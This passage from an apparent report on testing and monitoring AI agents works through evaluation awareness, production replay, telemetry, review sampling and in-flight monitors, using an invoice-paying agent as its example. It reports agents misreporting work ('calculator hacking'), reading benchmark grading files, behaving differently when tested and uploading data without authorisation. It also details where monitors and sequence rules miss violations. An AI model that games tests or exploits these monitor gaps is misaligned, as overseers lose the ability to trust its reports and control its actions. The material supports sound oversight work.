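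*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues that an agent is being tested into those in the task and those in the environment. The researchers took tasks from their institute's own use of Claude Code and reran them inside test scaffolding. A strange task is a fairly minor problem if real users ask for equally strange things, because the agent would be suspicious in deployment too. Clues in the scaffolding are worse because they appear only in the test.

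*EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a shared benchmark for measuring how well models can tell tests from deployment. A model reads 413 records from tests and 333 from deployment, and answers a question about where each one came from. Agent runs make up 24% of the test records but 44% of the deployment records, so a model could do a little better than chance by guessing that agent runs come from deployment. Anyone using the benchmark for an agent should therefore compare results within the agent runs.

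A model may recognise more than it writes down. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), an automated judge gives the top awareness score of 10 when a model states, without being given a hint, that it is in a safety test and explains how it knows. A model that recognised the test but didn't mention it could get a low score.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) concerns this unstated awareness of being tested. It lists matched opening lines such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The company could similarly run the same invoices under both lines and compare the agent's tool calls. A difference would be a bad sign even if the agent's written reasoning never mentioned a test. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since the agent might not treat either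 line as true.

### Rebuilding tests from real work

A more direct remedy is to build the test from production data. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count the bad replies, which gives a forecast rate that the developer can check after release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models. On all three measures of awareness, the rebuilt conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

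For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model gave better forecasts in nine of 20 categories, and overall the new method had no statistically supported advantage over that assumption. The method seems most useful when a new version behaves differently from the last, which is when the company most needs a warning.

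The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the replay environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error across all categories would have been about 2.5-fold.

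Agents are harder to replay than chats because their tools act on a changing world. For example, a new agent tested on a live bank's systems could cause the losses that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model compared real and simulated endings. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them; guessing would give 50%.

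The company could do the same with a read-only copy of its order database and a simulated bank. But the first version of the invoice agent has no earlier runs to replay, so the company would have to start from its clerks' records, which contain the invoices and payments but none of an agent's intermediate steps.

### Turning results into a decision

A failure rate doesn't tell the company whether to release the agent, because people may catch some of the failures. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing the agent and its human reviewers as one system. Their framework, READY, needs a target reliability and a rule for choosing which work people review. In the simplest version, the agent finishes its work and a person reviews it if some signal, such as the agent's stated confidence, falls below a threshold. The reliability of the whole system is

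R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of work accepted without review, a is the success rate of that work, and h is the success rate of reviewed work.

Suppose the company accepts 70% of the invoice agent's payments without review, based on the agent's confidence, and 99.8% of those are right. If reviewers get 99% of the remaining cases right, the system is 99.56% reliable, with about nine bad runs a day. If reviewers get only 95% right, reliability falls to 98.4% and bad runs rise to 33 a day, although the agent hasn't changed.

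The company uses half of the test cases to choose the threshold, looking for the cheapest rule that meets the target, then tests that rule unchanged on the other half. To pass, the lower end of the confidence interval must be above the target. With a target of 99.5%, the 99.56% system would probably fail on 600 held-out invoices. It would typically make two or three errors, and even two are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. If the company then adjusts the threshold, it has to test the new one on new invoices.

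Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, so an ordinary benchmark would show almost no difference between them. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. The comparison is still a good reason to test how well an agent's confidence identifies its mistakes.

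In its basic form, READY counts a wrong payment of €50 and one of €500,000 as one failure each. It also allows a limit on severe losses, and a company that pays invoices should set one. The framework also specifies when a result expires. If the company changes only the target or the cost of review, it can recalculate from the stored results. If it changes the scoring rules, it can rescore old runs, provided the records contain the necessary data. A material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of invoices it handles requires new runs.

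### Rare failures, long use and unforeseen conditions

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to catch. To show with 95% confidence that the invoice agent makes no more than one disastrous payment a year, the company would need about 2.2 million clean runs, the equivalent of three years of normal work. Replaying production data doesn't remove this limit, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

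Tests before deployment can also miss problems that develop over long use. *AGENTS4D* includes cases with hostile content planted in memory, but every run starts fresh, so the benchmark can't show what happens as an agent builds up its own notes. In its fourth month, the invoice agent might wrongly note that a supplier's new bank account has passed a check, and then rely on that note for every later invoice. A test that begins with an empty memory wouldn't contain the note. The company could test with made-up notes, but it would have to guess what mistakes the agent might record.

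Tests can also miss problems that arise only under conditions nobody thought to include. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through rebuilt conversations would have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, studied in retrospect. Old conversations may also miss problems that depend on a new tool. If the company later lets the invoice agent negotiate early-payment discounts by email, last quarter's invoices will contain no negotiations to replay.

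## Reviewing deployment telemetry across many runs

In its first ten weeks of live operation, the invoice agent completes 140,000 runs, far more than the company could afford to run as tests. Some will contain failures the tests missed, such as a payment based on a false note from weeks earlier. The company can look for these failures in its deployment telemetry. Its chances of finding them depend on what it records, where the records come from and how many of them anyone reads.

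### What to record

Wang and colleagues divide an agent's activity into three classes of event. Cognitive events are changes in the agent's internal state, such as starting a plan, setting a goal or reading from memory. Action events reach outside the agent, such as calling a tool or requesting authorisation. Coordination events involve other agents or people, such as starting a subagent or escalating a case to a human. Each event also includes the agent's identity, its tier and the policy that applies.

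For the invoice agent, the main fields would be these:

| Field | Event class | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration version | Attached to every event | Did the failures begin when the company changed a prompt, tool or spending limit? |
| Tool calls and their results | Action | Which account did the supplier register return, and which account did the agent pay? |
| Approvals | Coordination | Who approved the payment, and how long did they look at it? |
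| Reasoning text, where available | Cognitive | Why did the agent accept a new bank account? |
| Memory reads | Cognitive | Did an old note take the place of a fresh check? |
| Messages between agents | Coordination | Did another agent supply the wrong order number? |

Some of these fields need a little more detail to be useful. The approval log needs times as well as names, so that the company can spot reflexive approvals. The entry for a memory read should include the text of the note and the number of the run that wrote it. If the note turns out to be false, the company can then find every payment that relied on it.

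It is less clear how much the cognitive events add. On the synthetic scenarios where MI9 detected nearly every violation, Wang and colleagues found that a system built on OpenTelemetry detected 94.0% and one built on LangSmith 68.5%. They attribute LangSmith's poor result to its lack of cognitive events, but the OpenTelemetry system lacked them too, so their absence can't explain most of LangSmith's shortfall. The scenarios' event logs also came in MI9's own format and included cognitive events. In a real agent, software can record a change of goal only if the agent's framework exposes it, and Wang and colleagues say some frameworks expose mainly actions.

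OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software produces as it runs. A common format matters because tools for analysing failures need more regular input than raw agent logs, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes as unstructured text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardises the field names in a "span", the timed record of one operation, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. A conversation ID links the spans of one session.

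The conventions have separate fields for the model that the agent requested and the model that answered, with the sample values "gpt-4" (a general name) and "gpt-4-0613" (a dated release). If a vendor points the general name at a newer release, the second field shows the change even though the company has changed nothing. The agent version field is less helpful by default, because software has to fill it in only if the application supplies a version. The company should therefore issue a new version number whenever it changes any part of the configuration, including the spending limit.

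The conventions also make recording message content opt-in. With the default settings, the company might know that the agent called the model 40 times and how much text each call used, but not what the invoice said. This default is reasonable for privacy but bad for investigating fraud. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reports that newer versions also cover planning and memory operations, but don't expose a model's private reasoning and still have "Development" status. The names may therefore change, so the company should note which version it used.

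### Why the records must come from outside the agent

The company can't rely only on the agent's own trajectory. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) explains that the smallest unit in a trajectory is a single action. If an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the trajectory contains the command that ran the script, but not which files the script read or where it sent them. The trajectory also contains only what the agent reports, so it is good evidence only if the agent cooperates.

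AgentSpy instead runs the agent in an isolated environment and records its activity at the boundary with the operating system. It captures every program the agent starts, every file it opens and every host it contacts, including those that its scripts use. In the evaluation, agents attempted each of 77 tasks three times. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the ordinary tests, 18% showed activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent had read the benchmark's grading files.

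A second analysis applied fixed security rules to the same kind of record. The rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. By the 3/n rule, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 6% per run, which would wrongly flag 120 of the invoice agent's runs every day. The company would want a longer trial before relying on the rules.

For the invoice agent, the bank's records are more useful than the operating system's. A list of hosts would confirm that the agent contacted the bank but not whom it paid. Suppose the payment tool times out, the agent tries again, and the bank executes both requests. The agent would honestly report what it saw, and its trajectory would contain one failure and one success, but the bank's record would contain two payments. The company should match the agent's records against the bank statement every day, using the run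 number as part of the payment reference.

Reasoning text has no outside source to check it against. An investigator can use it to decide where to look, but the company shouldn't accept "bank details verified" in the reasoning as proof that a check took place. The register's own log can show whether it did. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, so the company may have to work without it.

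### Random, risk-weighted and full review

Suppose the company's clerks can read 200 runs a day, a tenth of the total, and one run in 1,000 goes wrong. If they choose runs at random, the chance that n reviewed runs include at least one bad one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the clerks have opened at least one bad run reaches 95% after they review about 2,995 runs, which takes 15 days. By then the agent has completed 30,000 runs, of which about 30 were bad. This calculation assumes that clerks recognise every bad run they open. If they recognise only 80%, it takes 19 days to reach a 95% chance of recognising at least one.

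Random review is slow, but it gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. After 30 days the clerks have read 6,000 runs. If six were bad, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.04% to 0.22%.

The company can find bad runs faster by choosing where to look. Say it marks runs with a new supplier, changed bank details or an unusually large payment. Suppose these marks cover 200 runs a day and, because trouble concentrates there, 80% of the bad ones. The clerks could then split their time in several ways:

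| Runs reviewed each day | Bad runs found per day | Days for a 95% chance of finding any bad run | Days for a 95% chance of finding an unmarked bad run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 0.2 | 15 | 75 |
| 150 marked, 50 unmarked | 1.2 | 3 | 270 |
| 200 marked | 1.6 | 2 | Never |

The last column shows the drawback of risk-weighted review. The marks reflect what the company already thinks is dangerous, so the clerks take much longer to find anything else. Reviewing only marked runs looks best as long as no fraudster has worked out how to avoid the marks.

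A failure rate estimated from a risk-weighted sample also needs a correction. Suppose that in 30 days the clerks find 36 bad runs among the marked ones and one among the rest. Dividing 37 by the 6,000 runs they read gives 0.6%, which is far too high. Instead, each bad run should count for the number of runs it represents. The clerks read three-quarters of the marked runs, so each bad one counts as 1.33. They read one in 36 of the others, so the single unmarked failure counts as 36. The total is 84 bad runs out of 60,000, or 0.14%. Nearly half of that estimate comes from one run, so the company shouldn't rely heavily on it. In most months the clerks would find no unmarked failures, and the estimate would drop to 0.08%.

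Reviewing every run requires software in practice. The monitor from the first section, with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate per run, would catch on average 1.6 of the two bad runs a day and raise about 100 false alarms. Checking those alarms would take half of the clerks' time. To find bad runs the monitor missed, they could spend the other half reading a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm. At that rate, they would need nearly five months for a 95% chance of finding one of the missed runs.

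Running a compute-intensive model over everything can also be wasteful. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on the suspicious share. They also point to network security, where firms may log just one packet in 1,000. But a single step in an agent's run may mean little without the others, so the company should keep or discard whole runs. If it kept each step independently with a probability of 10%, it would retain both a database query and the email that leaked its contents only 1% of the time.

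#### Deciding what counts as a bad run

Reviewers need a description of a failure before they can search for it. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied hundreds of runs of the company's coding assistant that users had marked with a "Dislike" button. The agents had ignored instructions, made changes nobody requested, got stuck in loops or repeatedly called tools incorrectly.

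Complaints help reviewers discover such categories but are a poor way to measure how common they are. A participant in the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues warned that automated requests for feedback may draw answers only from unhappy users. To measure how common their categories were, Nanda and colleagues built language-model classifiers and ran them on 10% of daily traffic, about 8,000 runs. They also ran the classifiers on a random sample of nearly 43,000 runs from five weeks and found at least one kind of misbehaviour in 29.2%.

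The classifiers had to have a precision of at least 80%. If a fifth of the flagged runs were false alarms, the correctly flagged share would be about 23% rather than 29%. Precision doesn't measure how many bad runs the classifiers missed, so the true share could be higher or lower than 29%.

Recording which model was used in each run also made it possible to compare two models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2% of runs, against 18.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). An overall failure rate would not have shown this difference. Developers may have given the two models different work, so the comparison is weaker than a test on identical tasks.

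### OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a much larger automated review, covering the coding agents it uses internally. The monitor had access to the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and it covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months. No alert reached the highest severity level, and about 1,000 were moderate. OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with reports from its employees.

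If there were 20 million trajectories, a thousand moderate alerts would be one in 20,000 runs. At that rate, the invoice agent would produce one moderate alert every ten days. This rate isn't comparable with Meta's 29%, which covers everyday mistakes such as repeated failed tool calls.

Finding no runs at the highest severity level is informative if the monitor is good at recognising severe cases. With perfect recall, 20 million runs without a severe case would put the rate below about one in 6.7 million, with 95% confidence. No pre-deployment test of a practical size could support a claim that strong. But if the monitor caught only 10% of severe cases, the same result would be compatible with about 30 severe runs in those five months.

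Recall may also be close to zero for some kinds of behaviour. If the monitor can't detect a particular trick, it will miss that trick however many runs it reviews. The monitor also judges severity, so it could rate a serious case as moderate if the record made it look harmless. It gave no run its highest severity rating, which is fairly good evidence against frequent, obvious disasters but much weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden ones.

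The employee reports help with this problem because employees notice bad runs independently of the monitor. Suppose employees had reported 60 bad runs and the monitor had flagged all of them. By the 3/n rule, the monitor would probably miss no more than 5% of such cases. However, this estimate would apply only to behaviour that employees notice, and both they and the monitor might miss an agent that quietly copied a file to the wrong place. Supplier complaints could serve the same purpose for the invoice agent, though a supplier who is overpaid may not complain.

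OpenAI's result is also hard to transfer to other companies because OpenAI has access to its models' reasoning. The invoice company may receive only encrypted reasoning from its provider, and its monitor would then have less information.

A clean five-month record is also weak evidence about later agents or other uses. Bühler and colleagues describe cases that OpenAI began to disclose in September 2026. In one, an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site, without authorisation, to get a web address it could cite. A record of the hosts an agent contacts would make such an upload easy to find.

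### Anthropic's measurements of autonomy in use

Telemetry can also test the assumptions behind a starting tier, such as how much freedom an agent has in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who use its Claude model through an API. The sample covers many kinds of agent, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link the calls into runs. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. There Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but the data covers only that one product.

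A turn in Claude Code is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed less than the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. An average would not have shown this growth. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have trusted the agent with more ambitious work.

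Experienced users also supervised the agent differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of approving every step. That seems plausible for code, which users can run and test, but it may not hold for invoices, where a wrong bank account is hard to spot by looking.

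Anthropic estimates that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest ones, even though mistakes are probably harder to spot in complex work.

Claude itself produced these labels. Manual checks showed that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security evaluations.

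The 0.8% is also easy to misread because it counts calls rather than runs. If the invoice agent makes one irreversible payment in each 40-step run, only 2.5% of its calls are irreversible, but every successful run contains one. To choose a tier, the company needs the share of runs that contain an irreversible call, which it can calculate only if it has linked the calls into runs.

### Obstacles to reviewing real work

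The report by Rao and colleagues draws together practitioners' problems with monitoring from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service remains consistent
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
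- large-scale effects on people and society

The report is a good guide to the obstacles practitioners face, but it doesn't measure how common each one is. Four of the obstacles matter particularly for the invoice agent.

The first is fragmented logging, where the model provider, the company and the bank each hold part of a payment's record. A shared run number solves much of this inside the company, but outside parties may refuse to hand over their part. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same difficulty for a bank whose agents check new clients, where several firms hold the relevant data and don't share it.

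A lack of ground truth (known correct answers) is harder to fix. If honest suppliers take up to 60 days to return duplicate payments, the failure count for last month is still incomplete. If past records show that half of all duplicates are discovered within 30 days, the company should estimate the total at that point as roughly double the number it knows about, then revise the estimate as it learns of more.

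However, invoices contain names, addresses and bank details, so privacy rules may lead the company to delete the full records after 30 days. If a supplier reported a problem on day 60, the evidence would be gone. One compromise is to delete the invoice text early but keep the payment reference, the configuration version and the order of tool calls. Investigators could then identify the run and see whether the agent skipped the register check, but they couldn't see what a forged invoice looked like.

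Anthropic's study shows another drawback of protecting privacy. To avoid exposing individual customers, it excluded groups of similar actions that came from too few of them. This protection is sensible, but it would remove from the results a dangerous use that only two or three customers had discovered.

Cost depends heavily on how the company stores its records. At each step, the model usually receives the run's whole history again. If each of the 40 steps adds 2,000 tokens (small units of text), the history contains 80,000 tokens by the end. Saving the full input to every model call would mean storing 1.64 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and most of them would be repeated. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which treats agent trajectories as a new type of data for databases, lists this repetition among the features that distinguish trajectories from ordinary logs. Storing each step once removes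 most of the expense without losing evidence. People's time is harder to save, and workshop participants told NIST that keeping a human in the loop raises the cost of monitoring.

Rao and colleagues leave open how often to review and how to balance automated checks against human ones. The company can partly work out the timing from its sample size. The clerks randomly sample 1,400 runs a week, which would include an average of 1.4 bad runs at a failure rate of 0.1%. They would find three or more in about one week out of six by chance alone. A weekly meeting works well for discussing individual failures, but the company should wait for at least a month of data before it treats a higher count as a change in the agent.

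## Watching a run while it can still be stopped

An in-flight indicator can stop a fraudulent payment only if its check finishes before step 38 and is right often enough that people take its alarms seriously. Some checks take less than a millisecond per step and others take several seconds, so it makes sense to start with the fastest and then consider what each slower kind adds.

### Fixed limits on permissions

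A fixed limit needs no judgement during the run. The company's payment tool can block any transfer above €5,000 that lacks a manager's approval, and any transfer to an account that isn't in the supplier register. OpenAI similarly keeps its own coding agents inside clear technical boundaries, so developers can move quickly on low-risk actions.

Limits can be too tight. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests software that predicts which permissions a task needs and withholds the others. With a small fine-tuned model, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, compared with 11% when Anthropic's Claude Haiku made the predictions. Haiku allowed more permissions, which left more risk in place. The invoice agent does the same job in every run, so the company can write the agent's permission list by hand and mostly avoid this problem.

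Defences can also allow an agent to do more than its task requires. *Ajar* (2026) tests for this by adding unnecessary tool calls to harmless tasks. For a banking task that involves reading a landlord's notice, the extra calls include checking the account balance, opening a different file and sending 0.01 to an attacker's account. Tests of five defences showed that excess permission has to be measured separately, because an agent can do its ordinary work well and resist known attacks while still having far more permission than it needs.

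People also loosen limits that get in their way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had created a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

### Rules over sequences of actions

A fixed limit checks one call at a time, so it can't detect a harmful combination of permitted calls. A sequence rule can. Wang and colleagues build these rules into MI9 as finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a matching event arrives. In their example, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds:

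| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent calls the bank transfer tool | Pending approval |
| Pending approval | A manager approves within 60 seconds | Accepted |
| Pending approval | 60 seconds pass without an approval | Violation |

If the invoice agent calls the tool at 10:00:00 and a manager approves at 10:00:45, the machine enters the "accepted" state. If nobody has approved by 10:01:00, the machine reports a violation, and MI9 selects how strongly to restrict the agent. The check takes little computation because the software stores only the current state of each rule and never rereads the run.

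As written, the rule detects a missing approval but doesn't prevent the payment. If the bank executes transfers immediately, the money will have been gone for a minute by the time the violation appears. The company should have the payment tool hold each transfer until the machine reaches "accepted". Similarly, in MI9's synthetic test, the system detected nearly every violation but blocked only 57.8% of the attempts during the run.

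#### Why late events cause misses

The agent, the bank and the approval system each report events separately, so the events may arrive out of order. MI9 holds them briefly in a buffer and sorts them. It processes any that miss this window in order of arrival.

A rule might forbid an agent from emailing an outsider after reading the customer database. If the agent reads the database at 10:00:00 and sends the email at 10:00:05, but the record of the read arrives half a minute late, the state machine checking the rule receives the email event first. It is still idle, so it ignores that event. When the read event arrives, it starts waiting for an email that has already been sent, and it misses the violation.

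Late records can also make the time limit inaccurate. Suppose the record of a transfer arrives 40 seconds late and the machine starts counting on arrival. A manager who took 90 seconds to approve the transfer would appear to have taken 50.

Wang and colleagues say that late events can cause missed violations but never false alarms, and they consider a missed violation the better error for a business. But their own example seems to allow false alarms. If a manager approves after 30 seconds but the record takes two minutes to arrive, the monitor times out and reports a violation that didn't happen. The company should therefore query the approval system directly before cancelling a payment.

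MI9 also keeps its machines per agent, so if the invoice agent handles several invoices in parallel under one identity, an approval for one payment could satisfy the rule for another. A separate machine for each payment reference would prevent this.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes software that checks each action a coding agent proposes against a larger set of rules, 170 in all, and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Seven further detectors look for dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a file of credentials, encoding it and uploading the result. The verdict was correct in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios and in 96.7% of another 630. The second figure was measured after Yang had patched the rules, so it probably overstates how well they handle new cases.

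### Risk scores for each step

People can only write rules against dangerous sequences of actions they have already thought of. Learned risk scores are meant to recognise sequences that nobody listed. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to produce two such scores before each action.

A language model first converts the proposed action and the agent's latest observation into lists of numbers. The small network combines these with a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts what the summary would become if the action went ahead. From that prediction it calculates a hazard score, for harm the action would cause directly, and a prefix-risk score, for a run that is heading towards harm. In the training data, the prefix-risk label is 1 for a harmful step and shrinks exponentially the further a step comes before the harmful one.

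Early signs of trouble are weak, so DreamGuard averages the prefix-risk scores in two ways. A moving average retains older evidence, and a short window responds to recent changes. DreamGuard then combines both averages with the hazard score. With equal weights of 1, the combined score is

S = 1 − (1 − hazard) × (1 − moving average) × (1 − recent window)

Two thresholds turn the scores into a decision:

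- **Block** the action if the hazard score reaches the block threshold.
- **Hold** it if the hazard score is lower but S reaches the hold threshold.
- **Pass** it otherwise.

Suppose the invoice agent has read an invoice with a new bank account, skipped the register and started to draft a payment. Drafting does no harm by itself, so the hazard score is only 0.1, but the two averages have risen to 0.4 and 0.5. S is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.73. This is above the hold threshold of 0.7 but below the block threshold of 0.8, so DreamGuard holds the action, and a clerk can check the account before any money moves.

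Lin and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

The SafetyDrift result is excellent, and DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.63 steps before the first harmful action. But the researchers also trained the network and set its thresholds on other runs from SafetyDrift. The test was also small, since all seven guardrails compared have false alarm rates on SafetyDrift that are multiples of 1/27. This suggests that the 3.7% rate was a single false alarm among 27 harmless runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

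The other three benchmarks are a better guide for a company that installs DreamGuard without retraining it. At the false-alarm rates on those benchmarks, DreamGuard would stop about 200 to 590 harmless invoices a day. Lin and colleagues recommend a light recalibration on the user's own data, which seems essential here.

DreamGuard also ran alongside a live agent based on GPT-5.1. It achieved a safety rate of 72.92%, the highest of the guardrails compared, and the agent's task utility was 90.38%.

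### A second model that reads the run

A language model can judge questions that are hard to express as a rule or a score, such as whether a user really asked for an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such monitor, a separate model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls before a potentially risky action. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to reach the wrong verdict, or tool results, which may contain hostile instructions. Another detector scans the tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

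In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. The invoice agent has a similar problem if a manager's approval of one new bank account makes the next one look approved.

Another method is to read the agent's activations, the numbers its model calculates internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise warning signs in them. The model produces its activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured no detectable delay when capturing them for one request at a time and a delay of 0.067% for batches of eight, not counting the probe itself. The company would need access to the model's internals, which vendors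 that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide.

### Setting an alarm threshold

To turn a score into an alarm, the company must choose a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to choose one with a statistical guarantee. In their method, a low score means danger, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold.

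The company first collects n harmless runs that played no part in training the monitor, and finds the lowest score in each. It then chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of those runs that would raise an alarm and ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate per run. The extra 1 stands for the next harmless run, which is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 runs. With 199 runs and a limit of 5%, no more than nine may raise an alarm.

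This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the company might have drawn. An unlucky sample could still produce a threshold with a false alarm rate of, say, 7%. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee, under which the rate exceeds the limit for only a small share of possible samples. If that share is 5%, an exact binomial calculation allows only four of the 199 runs to raise an alarm. This stricter threshold misses more bad runs.

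The researchers tested both versions on mathematical reasoning and on harmful conversations. A single threshold performed about as well as more complicated statistical methods and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution. The quality of the score made a large difference. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while scores from the generating model's own word probabilities caught about half. None of these tests involved an agent using tools, so they provide little evidence about recall on invoices.

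The guarantee also depends on later runs resembling the sample. DreamGuard sets its thresholds with a similar count, but its false alarm rate rose from 3.7% on the benchmark used to calibrate it to 29.4% on another.

#### What a low false alarm rate requires

Gao argues that a company should settle eight points before it claims a low false alarm rate. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

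| Field | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Target: the event the alarm predicts | A payment to an unverified account |
| Observability: what a monitor without activations could use | The invoice and all tool calls and results so far |
| Identity: cases that must stay together when dividing the data | All invoices from one supplier |
| Timing: when the monitor reads the score | Before the payment at step 38 |
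| Unit: what counts as one false alarm | One harmless run, however many of its steps trigger |
| Comparator: a monitor that the new one should beat | A text classifier with the same information |
| Calibration: the data and procedure that set the threshold | Separate harmless runs, with the threshold fixed before testing |
| Cost: the burden of monitoring and alarms | Running time, clerks' time and delayed payments |

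The company also needs enough independent harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is no higher than α, it needs at least

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This is the exact version of the earlier 3/n rule. It gives 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Repeat runs of the same invoice don't count as separate cases. Having 59 cases makes it possible to set a threshold, but the monitor may still miss most bad runs at that threshold.

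Gao tested activation probes in four settings, and none met all the requirements. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile text tries to redirect an agent, one probe gave an unsafe attempt a higher score than a safe one 92% of the time. Yet with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance, but two more would hardly have changed the result. Other probes, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, produced them in 18.7% to 20.0% of test cases.

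Another setting had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few for Gao's procedure to set a threshold. Without a threshold there could be no alarms, so reporting a false alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

On a set of high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% threshold. Probes may therefore be useful as one input among several, though Gao's evidence doesn't support using their alarms alone.

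### How step errors add up

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step would flag about 3.9% of harmless 40-step runs if the errors were independent (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). That is about 78 of the invoice agent's 1,998 harmless runs a day. With two bad runs a day and 90% recall, the monitor would also raise an average of 1.8 correct alarms a day. Its precision would be 1.8 / (1.8 + 78), or about 2%, so a clerk would investigate about 44 alarms for each bad run caught.

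Gao notes that if false alarms at different steps are not independent, the false alarm rate per run could be anywhere from the rate for one step to 40 times that rate. Here that means 0.1% to 4%, or two to 80 false alarms a day. The step rate alone leaves too much uncertainty, so the company has to measure the rate on whole runs.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the monitor could raise only 1.8 false alarms a day, or 0.09% of harmless runs. The company would need about 3,300 independent harmless runs to show that a threshold meets this target. The agent completes that many in two days, but the clerks, checking 200 a day, would need about 17 days to confirm that they are harmless. If a fraudulent run was left in the sample and had the most suspicious score, it could shift the threshold so far that the monitor would miss similar frauds later.

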